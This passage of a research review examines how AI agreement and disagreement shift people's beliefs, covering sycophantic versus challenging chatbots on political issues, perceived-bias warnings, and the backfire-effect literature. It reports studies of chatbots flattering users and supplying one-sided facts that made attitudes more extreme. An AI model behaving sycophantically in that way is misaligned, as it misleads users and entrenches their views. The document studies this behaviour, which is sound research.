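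The pattern is similar for how often beliefs changed. The AI opposed participants in about 43% of all trials. Combined with the shares reported earlier, this implies that when the AI disagreed, people switched sides about 48% of the time and held their view less strongly another 21% of the time, so roughly seven in ten moved toward the AI's view. When the AI agreed, only about half became more convinced, although some of the others had little room left on the scale to do so.

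People gave up contradicted answers about as often in this study (48%) as in the self-diagnosis experiment (45.7%). Yet one study suggests that disagreement hardly matters and the other that it matters more than agreement. The tasks differed in many ways, but much of the apparent conflict comes from how each study measured the people who switched. The self-diagnosis study averaged their confidence in the new answer with everyone else's ratings, while Wu and colleagues counted how far they had moved from the old one.

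The slider is also biased, but in the opposite direction. If a participant's first rating is extreme by accident and the second is milder, the measure counts the change as movement toward an AI that disagreed or away from one that agreed, which makes disagreement look more powerful. Participants could see their first rating marked on the slider, which should have limited these accidental changes, but no group answered twice without an AI message, so the size of the changes can't be measured. This bias is unlikely to explain a difference of 25 points or a large fall in wrong answers.

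The messages also differed in how much evidence they contained and how sure they sounded. People switched more often after messages with several facts, sources and statistics than after messages with only one or so. The average shift was 10.6 points for hedged messages, 15.6 for plainly worded ones and 13.2 for emphatic ones, which used phrases such as "undoubtedly". Only the plain wording produced clearly more switching than the hedged wording. An AI that contradicts someone therefore seems more likely to change their mind by supplying evidence than by insisting that it is right.

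Participants with stronger initial beliefs switched sides less often and shifted their beliefs less. This could be bias, but Bayes' rule also usually predicts less switching among them, since a message strong enough to push a belief of 60% below 50% may leave a belief of 95% well above it.

### Betting on house prices

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on advice from people. In Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, pairs of participants met, then separately judged from photographs whether the asking price of each house was above or below a given figure. They bet between 1 and 60 cents on each judgment. Later, in brain scanners, they saw what they believed were their partner's judgment and bet, and could raise or lower their own bet. An algorithm actually produced the partner's answers,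 which agreed with the participant's half the time.

The 31 participants in the final analysis raised their bets by an average of 7.94 cents when the partner agreed and cut them by 3.57 cents when the partner disagreed, a statistically significant difference in size. Initial bets averaged about 32 cents, near the middle of the range, so people had roughly equal room to move either way. When the experiment hid the partner's answer, bets changed by only 0.09 cents, so a general drift can't explain the result, though it might explain the self-diagnosis result. A pilot study with 17 people had found the same pattern.

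How much the bets should have changed is less clear. Participants won the amount they bet if their judgment was correct and lost it if it was wrong, so anyone who cared only about average winnings would bet the maximum whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. People who bet 32 cents must have been following a more cautious rule. One such rule is to bet in proportion to one's edge, the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. Participants were right only 52% of the time, an edge of 4 points. If the partner was equally good and judged independently, agreement would raise the edge to about 8 points and disagreement would reduce it to zero. These changes are equal in size, so by this standard participants reacted too little to both messages, especially disagreement.

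Kappes and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people paid attention to how sure their partner was. When the partner agreed, participants tended to make larger final bets if the partner had bet more (a correlation of 0.27 after controlling for the initial bet). When the partner disagreed, the size of the partner's bet had almost no relationship to the participant's final bet (a correlation of 0.05), even though a larger opposing bet should have made participants cut their own bet further. Participants remembered the partner's bet equally well in both cases, so they hadn't overlooked it. The researchers suspect that people treat a contrary opinion as plainly wrong, which makes its strength seem irrelevant.

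Copying might also explain part of this result. Seeing a large number could lead people to bet more, whether the partner agreed or disagreed with them. This would add to the effect of the partner's confidence after agreement but work against it after disagreement, where the two could cancel out. Simulations by Kappes and colleagues showed that people who used the partner's opinion without bias would not have produced the observed pattern, but copying is a different kind of error. An experiment could test for it by showing participants a large number unrelated to the partner's confidence.

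The main limit on applying these findings to AI advice is that participants could change their bet but not their answer. Kappes and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found stronger confirmation bias among people committed to a decision, such as buyers who have already paid for a product. The design also removes the ambiguity about switching, since every bet refers to the original answer. But someone who became convinced that the partner was right could only cut their bet to 1 cent, whereas participants in the self-diagnosis experiment could adopt the AI's answer, and often did.

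Kappes and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently if they could reverse their judgments. They cite a perceptual experiment by Stephen Fleming and colleagues in which participants could do this, were paid for accuracy and showed no confirmation bias. But those participants saw the new evidence for themselves, and that kind of evidence is harder to dismiss than another person's opinion.

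The betting experiment is therefore the better evidence that disagreement can have a weaker effect than agreement, at least for people committed to an answer. Users of an AI assistant are sometimes committed, for instance when they ask about a purchase they have already made, but not when they ask which of several diagnoses is most likely and would lose nothing by changing their mind.

### High confidence and contrary evidence

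Commitment can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes neglect contrary evidence even when they are free to change their answer. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) had participants watch a cloud of moving dots, decide whether it was drifting left or right, and rate their confidence. They then saw more dots moving in the same true direction and answered again. The extra evidence was always helpful, and participants earned more for being right and for knowing how likely they were to be right.

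People who are confident are usually also right more often. To separate confidence from accuracy, the researchers increased the number of dots moving in both directions, which made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. In a study of 28 people, those whose confidence rose most also had the largest drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69). The average rise in confidence was only 2.4 percentage points, so the evidence comes mainly from differences between people.

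Confident people may have good reason to change their minds less often, because they are carrying over strong earlier evidence. To distinguish this from bias, Rollwage and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to the second decisions of another 23 people. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which moves up or down until it reaches one of two limits and triggers an answer. If confident people only carry over earlier evidence, their total should start closer to the limit for their original answer, but new evidence should count as much as it otherwise would. If they are biased, new evidence should count for more when it supports that answer and for less when it contradicts it.

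Both things happened, and the bias in how people used new evidence was the larger effect. Brain recordings from another 25 people were consistent with this. After a confident decision, the brain signal that normally tracks incoming evidence responded more strongly to supporting dots and hardly at all to contrary ones.

The design leaves some doubt about why participants neglected contrary evidence. Both sets of dots always moved in the same direction, so the second set contradicted a participant's first answer only when that answer was wrong. An inattentive participant might misjudge both sets without being biased toward their first answer. But inattention would normally make people less confident, and the neglect was greatest after confident mistakes.

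*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem. Thirty people watched 12 discs appear one after another at varying angles and had to estimate the centre of the distribution they came from. After six discs, they said whether the centre lay to the left or right of a reference line. The next six could fall on either side, so supporting and contrary evidence appeared within the same trial. The discs just after the decision had more influence on the final estimate when they supported that decision.

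Brain recordings suggested why. Contrary discs left as precise a trace in the visual areas of the parietal cortex as supporting discs did, but people used it less in their final estimate. This is more hopeful than the finding that confident people hardly register contrary evidence. Park and colleagues argue that if the information is still available, people may be able to correct the bias with deliberate effort.

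People neglect contrary evidence even in these tasks, which have no emotional or political content, so the neglect doesn't depend on wanting to be right about something important. But noticing a few dots is very different from reading an AI's reasons for rejecting a diagnosis, so the size of the effect in one is a poor guide to its size in the other.

People may favor evidence that agrees with a suggested answer even when they have no choice of their own to defend. On some trials, Park and colleagues replaced the left-or-right decision with an outside cue that was correct 75% of the time. Participants then gave more weight to discs that agreed with the cue, although the effect was weaker than after their own decisions. An AI assistant that states its verdict before presenting the evidence might similarly influence how users weigh that evidence, even if they had no prior opinion.

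## Political attitudes after talking with validating and challenging chatbots

In experiments on political issues, challenging chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme by about as much as validating chatbots made them more extreme. This is surprising because people may have defended their political opinions for years, and the betting experiment suggests that people give less weight to contrary opinions once they have committed to an answer. The challenging chatbots had this effect even though people saw them as highly biased. Another experiment suggests that suspicion of political bias reduces the effect of an AI's corrections by only about a quarter.

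### Three experiments with a control conversation

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Participants rated their position on a political issue and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the validating chatbot to affirm the participant's perspective, and the challenging one to question it and open the participant up to other views. The unprompted chatbot had no special instructions. Control participants talked with a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

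The first experiment was about gun control. In the second, participants discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The table lists the groups in each experiment, as Hedrih describes them.

| Experiment | Participants | Models | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,083 | GPT-4o | validating, challenging, unprompted, pets |
| Second | 1,019 | GPT-5 | validating, challenging, unprompted, pets |
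| Third | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | validating and challenging, each with or without facts; pets |

These experiments had a control group, unlike the ones on personal quarrels, so they can show whether the validating chatbot, the challenging one or both changed people's attitudes.

### How far attitudes moved in each direction

Iyer (2025) quotes the main estimates in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The validating chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. The quote mentions the control group only for this decrease, but the increases are presumably relative to it too. The figures seem to come from the gun-control experiment, because Iyer reports them alongside a result for an unprompted GPT-4 model.

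Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that challenging chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty. Some press accounts have said that these chatbots lowered neither relative to the control, but the quoted estimate contradicts this for extremity. The null result that Iyer describes is for the unprompted chatbot. The researchers had predicted that it would make attitudes more extreme, but it had no significant effect.

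If both figures are relative to the control, the validating and challenging chatbots left people about 5 points apart, with each chatbot responsible for roughly half the gap. The rise and the fall differ by only 0.4 points, which is too little in an experiment of this size to be evidence that one chatbot had a larger effect than the other.

Detecting an asymmetry is harder than detecting either effect, because both effects depend on the same control group. Let V, D and C be the average changes in extremity in the validating, challenging and control groups. The gain from validation is V − C and the loss from challenge is C − D, so the difference between them is:

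(V − C) − (C − D) = V + D − 2C

If the groups are equally large and variable, the standard error of this difference is √3 times that of the gain or the loss. Detecting an asymmetry therefore takes three times as many people as detecting a gain or loss of the same size. With 1,083 people in four equal groups, a difference of 0.4 points would be significant only if individual changes had a standard deviation below about 1.4 points. Ratings of a political issue almost certainly vary more than that.

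The data are therefore compatible with equal effects on extremity but don't prove them. It is less clear whether the effects on certainty are equal, because the abstract reports a fall after challenge without giving its size. If certainty fell by much less than the 4.04 points it rose after validation, the result would resemble the one for confidence in the self-diagnosis experiment.

Extremity has the same problem as confidence when people change sides. It normally means the distance between a person's rating and the neutral midpoint. Someone who moves from 70 to 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 has shifted 30 points away from their original position but lost only 10 points of extremity. If challenging chatbots made more people change sides than the conversation about pets did, the fall of 2.28 points understates the chatbots' effect on the original attitude.

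If many participants already held strong views, they had little room to strengthen them, so the measured effect of validation may be too small. The uncounted switches would make the effect of challenge look too small as well. The two nearly equal figures are therefore only approximate evidence about the underlying beliefs.

Both effects are small. By comparison, participants' ratings of controversial opinions shifted an average of 10.9 points toward the AI's position in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, but that experiment had no group without an AI message, and its measure counted the full distance when someone changed sides. Long-standing partisan issues may also be harder to shift than the opinions in that experiment. A change of two or three points after one short conversation could still matter if it accumulated over many conversations, but the three experiments measured the effect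 of only one.

In Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems, a default chatbot had much the same effects on enjoyment and engagement as a validating one. But on gun control, the default model did not measurably entrench people's views. Default chatbots may validate users less on politics than on relationships. If so, findings about deliberately validating chatbots don't describe what people usually get when they ask about a political issue.

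### One-sided facts and validation

A validating chatbot usually tells users that their view is reasonable and also gives them facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment by making one version of each chatbot that supplied facts and another that only validated or disagreed.

When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked with the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked with the challenging one. This difference did not appear when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that a one-sided presentation of facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

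The chatbot that validated people without giving facts did not make their political attitudes more extreme, which counts against the idea that agreement on personal dilemmas raises confidence simply by making people feel comfortable. Personal dilemmas could still be different, since few people can look up whether they treated a friend badly, and another person's approval may be most of the evidence they can get.

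The difference found when chatbots used facts is stronger evidence than the lack of a difference when they didn't. If the five groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for a comparison between two chatbots would extend about 0.18 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so validation without facts could have had a modest effect. To show that facts matter more, the researchers would also need to directly compare the difference with facts to the difference without them.

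Participants who talked with validating chatbots also became more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Approval seems a more likely cause than evidence, because facts about gun control aren't evidence of a person's empathy. But participants may have felt more intelligent because they had just learned several good arguments for their view.

Facts play an important part in changing political attitudes, so the change looks more like people learning from a biased sample than like flattery overcoming their judgment. A person who hears five true facts in favour of gun control and none against it has some reason to become more convinced, provided they think the selection was fair. Their mistake is assuming that it was, which is the same error that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* derives in its model.

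Participants in these experiments seemed to make that assumption. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. People were therefore less suspicious of one-sided facts when the facts supported their own views. If they had judged both chatbots equally one-sided, they could have discounted both sets of facts.

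### An opposing chatbot that people trusted less

The challenging chatbots made attitudes more moderate even though people saw them as biased, so perceived bias can't have cancelled their effect. A smaller experiment also found that a chatbot could influence people who distrusted it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The GPT-3.5 chatbot always opposed the participant's arguments, always reinforced them, or gave one argument for and one against.

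The researchers classified each participant's stance before and after the conversation as supporting the statement, opposing it or unclear. Stances changed for 16 of the 27 people (59%) who talked with the opposing chatbot, 9 of 27 (33%) with the reinforcing one and 9 of 29 (31%) with the balanced one.

The statistical evidence is weak. In their results, Song and colleagues report a significant difference only between the opposing and balanced chatbots, although their summary table also lists one between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots. Applying the same kind of test to the counts gives a p-value of about 0.056 for that second comparison, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons.

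A third of the people whose chatbot completely agreed with them changed their stance, which is also odd. Some may have given vaguer answers the second time, since moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. If about 30% of people would have changed category anyway, the opposing chatbot caused fewer than 30% of its users to change, roughly half the headline figure.

The experiment recorded only changes of stance, so it can't show how much more convinced the reinforcing chatbot made anyone. Its clearest finding is about trust, which averaged 5.49 on a seven-point scale for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The trust questions asked whether the advice seemed impartial, objective and credible, so the opposing chatbot's low score largely reflects perceived bias. People who talked with it still often praised its reasoning and logic.

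Part of the distrust came from the design. Because the chatbot had to oppose whatever the participant said, it sometimes reversed its position when the participant changed theirs, and two participants noticed. A chatbot that argued from a consistent position might seem less arbitrary. Song and colleagues also point out that their topic was abstract and unlikely to be part of anyone's identity, which may have made participants more willing to listen than they would be on gun control or abortion.

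After talking with a chatbot, participants discussed the same topic with a research assistant who followed a script and at first disagreed with them. Those who had talked with the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement with the assistant in 49% of the exchanges analysed, compared with 31% for those who had talked with the opposing chatbot. Validation apparently didn't make participants more combative toward someone who disagreed. But Song and colleagues treated the exchanges as independent even though each participant contributed about six, which exaggerates the statistical strength of this result.

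### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased against their side

A distrusted chatbot can change minds and still have less influence than a trusted one. Ratings collected after a conversation can't show how much distrust reduced the chatbot's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, avoided this problem by creating distrust before the conversation.

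The study's 2,144 US respondents each held at least one of six economic views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Respondents chose between a statement of the misconception and one of the consensus view, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then tried to persuade them of the consensus view over three rounds. The researchers told it to choose its arguments, tone and style strategically, but not to invent evidence or deceive.

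Before the conversation, one group saw no warning and another read that AI systems in general may be biased. The two remaining groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. One of these two groups saw a stronger version, which added true details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats).

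| Warning | Average change in agreement with the misconception | Loss of persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | – |
| AI in general may be biased | about −1.17 | about 2%, not significant |
| Biased against the respondent's side | −0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Same, with details about Altman | −0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The strongest warning therefore reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 0.34 points, leaving nearly three-quarters of it intact. It reduced complete changes of mind by a larger proportion. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34.4% fully reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% did so after the strongest one, a relative fall of about 36%.

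The general warning shows that merely mentioning bias did little. Its effect on persuasion, calculated from the coefficients in DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, was 0.03 points with a standard error of 0.09. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more because they suggested that the AI was on the other side. That suspicion could make an AI's disagreement, in particular, less persuasive.

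The 28% figure may be somewhat low. Every group talked with ChatGPT about the misconception, so we can't tell how much agreement would have fallen without the conversation. Some fall was likely because the researchers selected people who had given high ratings, and high ratings tend to be lower when people are asked again. If 0.2 of the 1.2-point fall wasn't due to persuasion, the loss of 0.34 would be about 34% of the remaining effect. The scale also gave everyone who switched to the consensus statement a score of 0, however strongly they now believed it, so it missed some of the change among people who switched. The warning reduced complete reversals by more than it reduced the average change.

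DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of conversation transcripts and judge which respondent was more argumentative and, in a separate task, which was more dismissive. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were not clearly more dismissive. This suggests that they resisted the AI by engaging with it rather than ignoring it.

This fits Tomaino's finding that people usually argue back less against an AI than against a person, which makes them easier to persuade. A warning about political bias may reduce that advantage by making the AI seem like an opponent worth arguing with. But people may also argue more because they remain unconvinced. An experiment could test this by giving some respondents a written correction they can't reply to. If arguing back protects their belief, the warning should reduce the effect of the written correction less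 than that of a conversation.

The effect of the warnings did not differ detectably between Republicans and Democrats, between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI more or less beforehand. These comparisons had less statistical power than the main one, so they may have missed smaller differences. Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but the conversation still reduced their agreement with the misconceptions.

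Real political hostility could weaken persuasion more than a paragraph of text does. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an experiment by Jin Woo Kim on the Affordable Care Act. Information about the policy moved opinions by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 when the researchers reinforced people's partisan identities and delivered the information rudely. Repeated attacks from politicians people trust might also have more influence than a single warning in a survey.

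DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that perceived bias can cause AI disagreement to be less persuasive, which the bias ratings in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues could not show. It doesn't by itself establish an asymmetry between agreement and disagreement, because ChatGPT contradicted everyone and nobody received agreement from an AI they suspected of bias. Such agreement might even be more convincing than usual, as when an opponent concedes a point. A formal account of distrust has to cover both agreement and disagreement.

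The challenging chatbots in those experiments lowered extremity by 2.28 points. If perceived bias weakened their effect by the same 28%, they would have lowered it by about 3.2 points had people not seen them as biased. This is only an illustration, because people in those experiments inferred the bias from the disagreement itself, and the topics and instructions were different. But it suggests that perceived bias could noticeably reduce the effect of disagreement and still leave it close in size to the effect of agreement.

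Perceived bias may do more harm by discouraging people from having such conversations at all. The strongest warning reduced respondents' willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again by 0.20 standard deviations. Rathje and colleagues report that people preferred validating chatbots and chose to interact with them over challenging ones, which is stronger evidence of avoidance than the stated intentions in the quarrel experiments. Even if a challenging chatbot moderates the views of everyone who talks to it, it will have little effect on people who choose the validating one.

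## Factual corrections, the backfire effect and parallel updating

Political scientists studied how people react to unwelcome corrections long before chatbots existed. Their more recent experiments, which are much larger than the early ones, have found that corrections usually work, though the effects fade. Before these experiments, many researchers and journalists believed for several years that correcting a political falsehood often made people believe it more strongly. If this backfire effect were common, an AI assistant that corrected its users could do more harm than one that said nothing. Some of the larger experiments also test for asymmetric updating more directly than most AI studies do, because they show the same message to people who agree with it and to people who don't.

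### The experiment on weapons in Iraq

The best-known evidence for the backfire effect comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war and warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, the article also described a CIA report that concluded Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the US invaded in 2003 and no program to make them. All the students then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before US forces arrived.

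Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed with this statement, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people argue silently against a correction they dislike, and can end up with more reasons for their old belief than they had before.

The conservative percentages come from very few people. They are consistent with groups of 19 and 14, which would mean that six of 19 conservatives agreed without the correction and nine of 14 agreed with it. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the method. Nyhan and Reifler got a statistically significant result because they ran a regression on all 130 students and assumed that the correction's effect changed steadily from the most liberal student to the most conservative.

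The wording may also have confused people. The correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical weapons, and a hurried reader could have taken this as support for the statement that he hid or destroyed them. In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran the experiment again with a shorter correction and a simpler statement, neither of which mentioned destroying weapons. This time the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Other changes could also explain the different result. Belief in the weapons had been falling among Republicans nationally, and fewer conservatives now saw Iraq as the country's most important issue.

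The 197 students in this second round also read articles on two other subjects. Some articles quoted Bush as saying that his tax cuts had helped to increase government revenue. Among the 60 conservatives, 36% of those who saw no correction agreed with this claim, compared with 67% of those who saw one, so the correction backfired again. The others concerned the false claim that Bush had banned stem cell research. Correcting it reduced belief among centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals, whom Nyhan and Reifler had expected to resist the correction.

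The four tests produced two backfires, one correction with no clear effect on the people most likely to resist it, and one that worked on them. It made no detectable difference whether the second round's articles appeared to come from the *New York Times* or Fox News, so distrust of a particular news outlet doesn't seem to explain the backfires.

The idea spread before the paper was published. Nyhan, in *Corrections research in Washington Post*, quotes that newspaper's report of a draft, which gave the figures for conservatives as 34% and 64%. The Spokesman-Review's *The Power of Misinformation* said in 2008 that the study called journalists' work into question. It described the backfire as happening to people in general, although the figures it relied on came from conservatives answering one question about Iraq.

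### Fifty-two corrections without a backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran a much larger test. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) describes five experiments in which 10,100 people saw corrections to 52 statements. None of the corrections backfired. According to Flynn and Li's *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, the corrections used neutral government sources, and the false claims appeared either alone or inside a longer news article.

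An early version of the study, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, found one backfire. Poynter (2016) reported that it concerned the weapons in Iraq and disappeared when Porter and Wood simplified the wording. A single backfire would not have been surprising anyway, because at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a correction that does nothing will look like a backfire in about one test out of 40.

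Corrections changed beliefs across the political spectrum. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports a significant change on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Responses depended slightly on whether people shared the ideology of the politician being corrected, so disagreement may be somewhat less persuasive when it contradicts someone's own side.

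Wood and Porter suggest that corrections rarely backfire because arguing against them takes effort, and most people avoid that effort. If they are right, AI corrections should be especially unlikely to backfire, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

The Logic of Science lists more than a dozen other papers, published up to 2023, that found no consistent backfire effect, and notes that Nyhan and Reifler co-wrote several of them. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) cites some exceptions. In two experiments, correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were wary of vaccination less willing to be vaccinated. This harmful result concerns what people intended to do, not how strongly they believed the myth. In another study it cites, some messages about climate change moved Republicans in the opposite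 direction from the one intended.

### Random errors that look like entrenchment

Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues argue that unreliable measures can produce apparent backfires, since some people will give a higher rating the second time by chance. Vague questions make ratings less reliable because people may interpret them differently each time.

Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 5 points on a 100-point scale, but each rating also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 7 points. The error in the difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so about 31% of people will give a higher rating after the correction. A researcher who counted these people as entrenched would report a common backfire effect even though nobody's belief had risen.

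A control group would reveal the mistake, because about half of its members would give a higher second rating even without seeing a correction. Random error affects averages less because the errors tend to cancel out, but an average of only 15 or 20 people can still be misleading.

### One message for supporters and opponents

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) makes the strongest case for parallel updating, the idea that people on both sides of a political issue respond to information by changing their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. The book reports experiments that randomly assign some people to see an argument, a video or some evidence and others to see something else or nothing, then compare the groups' attitudes. In many of them, the researchers recorded people's views beforehand, so they could estimate the effect separately for supporters and opponents.

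Parallel updating is relevant to whether agreement changes beliefs more than disagreement does, because a message that agrees with a policy's supporters contradicts its opponents. Suppose supporters rate the policy 75 out of 100 on average and opponents rate it 25. Both groups then read an argument for the policy, which raises supporters to 80 and opponents to 30. Agreement has strengthened the supporters' view by 5 points, the same amount by which disagreement has weakened the opponents' view. If disagreement had less effect, the opponents might have risen only to 26. A backfire would have taken them below 25.

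Both groups read the same words here, whereas in many AI experiments the agreeing and disagreeing replies contain different arguments, which weakens those experiments. But the groups consist of different people, and opponents might be easier to persuade in general, perhaps because they know less about the subject. A complete test therefore also needs a message arguing for the other side.

For example, suppose a message in favour of a policy moves supporters 4 points toward its position and opponents 6, while a message against the policy moves supporters 2 points toward its position and opponents 4. Disagreement then has more effect than agreement for the favourable message (6 points versus 4), but less for the unfavourable one (2 versus 4). Averaged over both messages, each moves people 4 points. The apparent asymmetries arise because opponents are easier to persuade and the favourable message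 is stronger.

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that allow this comparison:

- **Gun control:** 2,122 US adults saw graphs from a fictitious study showing that gun laws reduced or increased deaths and assaults, or saw no evidence.
- **Minimum wage:** About 1,170 people watched two videos, which were both for raising the minimum wage, both against, one of each, or neutral.
- **Death penalty:** About 680 people with clear views read two fictitious research reports, each finding that the death penalty reduced crime, increased it or had no clear effect.

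The table shows how far people moved toward a message's position, adjusted for their earlier answers or personal characteristics. A negative number means they moved away from it. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, they are compared with people who saw one item on each side.

| Outcome | Agreeing message, supporters | Agreeing message, opponents | Disagreeing message, supporters | Disagreeing message, opponents |
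|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars) | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| Support for raising it (1 to 7) | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7), per report | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Belief that it deters crime (1 to 7), per report | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Support for stricter gun laws (share of people) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gun policy index | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.05 |

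People moved toward the message in 23 of these 24 cases, and 11 of the 24 estimates were statistically significant. The one estimate in the opposite direction, among supporters of gun control, was smaller than its standard error. Guess and Coppock ran the gun control experiment within two weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, and they suspect that the national debate had made opinions hard to move.

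The preferred minimum wage is the most useful outcome for testing asymmetry because people could name any amount from $0 to $25 and few chose amounts near either end. Averaged over supporters and opponents, agreeing videos moved people's answers by $1.05 and disagreeing videos by $1.15. Compared with the neutral videos instead, the effects are about $1.00 and $1.20. There is no sign that disagreement had less effect, but the 10-cent difference in the main comparison has a standard error of at least 31 cents. Agreement could therefore have had up to about 50 cents more effect than disagreement, or disagreement up to about 70 cents more than agreement.

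On most of the other outcomes, disagreement had a larger effect than agreement, partly because of a ceiling effect. Supporters of a higher minimum wage already averaged 6.3 out of 7 after seeing one video on each side, so an agreeing video could hardly raise their support further. Opponents of the death penalty similarly averaged 1.8 on a scale that started at 1. Although these outcomes are good evidence that disagreement changes minds, they are weak evidence that it has a larger effect than agreement.

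Average effects can also hide a few people who became entrenched, so Guess and Coppock checked whether opinions varied more after people saw evidence. Opinions varied more in one of the groups that watched one video on each side of the minimum wage debate than in the group that watched neutral videos. This could mean that the videos backfired for some people, or only that some people's opinions moved further than others'.

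A coding error had made the measures of variation for the gun control experiment inaccurate, and Guess and Coppock (2019) corrected them. A later note, *Errata*, lists eight other mistakes in the published article, none of which changes its conclusions.

### When both sides move, but not equally

Showing that people's views move in the same direction is easier than showing that they move by the same amount. Coppock's 2021 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* distinguishes a strong form of the parallel updating hypothesis, in which information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, in which nobody's views move against the information on average. He accepts that the strong form is false, but thinks the differences between groups are rarely large enough to matter politically.

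His opening example shows why the distinction is important. Online participants and policy professionals read a *Wall Street Journal* article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax, in which everyone above a certain income pays the same rate. Among the online participants, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' by 0.54. Among the professionals, it raised Republicans' support by 0.52 and Democrats' by 0.29.

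Coppock presents this as clear evidence of parallel updating, and it does count against a backfire effect among Democrats. But the online Republicans, who already favoured a flat tax more, moved about twice as far as the Democrats. The difference of 0.59 points has a standard error of 0.25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People giving agreement more weight than disagreement would produce this result, but so could the article naming its author as a Republican, or Republicans being easier to persuade about taxes. Without an article against the flat tax, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

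In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss the book. John Sides asks whether updating is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Andrew Little argues that motivated reasoning often weakens the effect of information without reversing it. On that view, the lack of backfires shows that disagreement has some effect, but it can't show that people treat agreement and disagreement alike.

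The scale also matters, because Bayes' rule doesn't predict equal movement in percentage points when the ratings are probabilities. Suppose supporters are 75% sure that a policy works, opponents are 25% sure, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Supporters should rise to about 82% and opponents to about 33%, changes of roughly 7 and 8 points. If both groups moved by 7 points, the opponents would be reacting slightly too little. The discrepancy is small in this example. Attitudes such as support for a tax have no agreed probability to which the rule could apply.

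### How quickly the effects fade

Most of these effects are small. Coppock puts the typical change at about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, after someone reads an article, watches an advertisement or sees a summary of a scientific finding. Newspaper opinion pieces can have larger effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that five of them, including the flat tax article, moved readers by an average of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

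The effects also shrink with time. Coppock estimates that about a third to a half of the original change remains after ten days. The opinion pieces still had a measurable effect after a month, and most of the fading seems to have happened in the first ten days. The table gives the results for the flat tax article.

| Group | Effect right after reading | Effect 10 days later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
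| Republicans, online | 1.13 | 0.91 | 80% |
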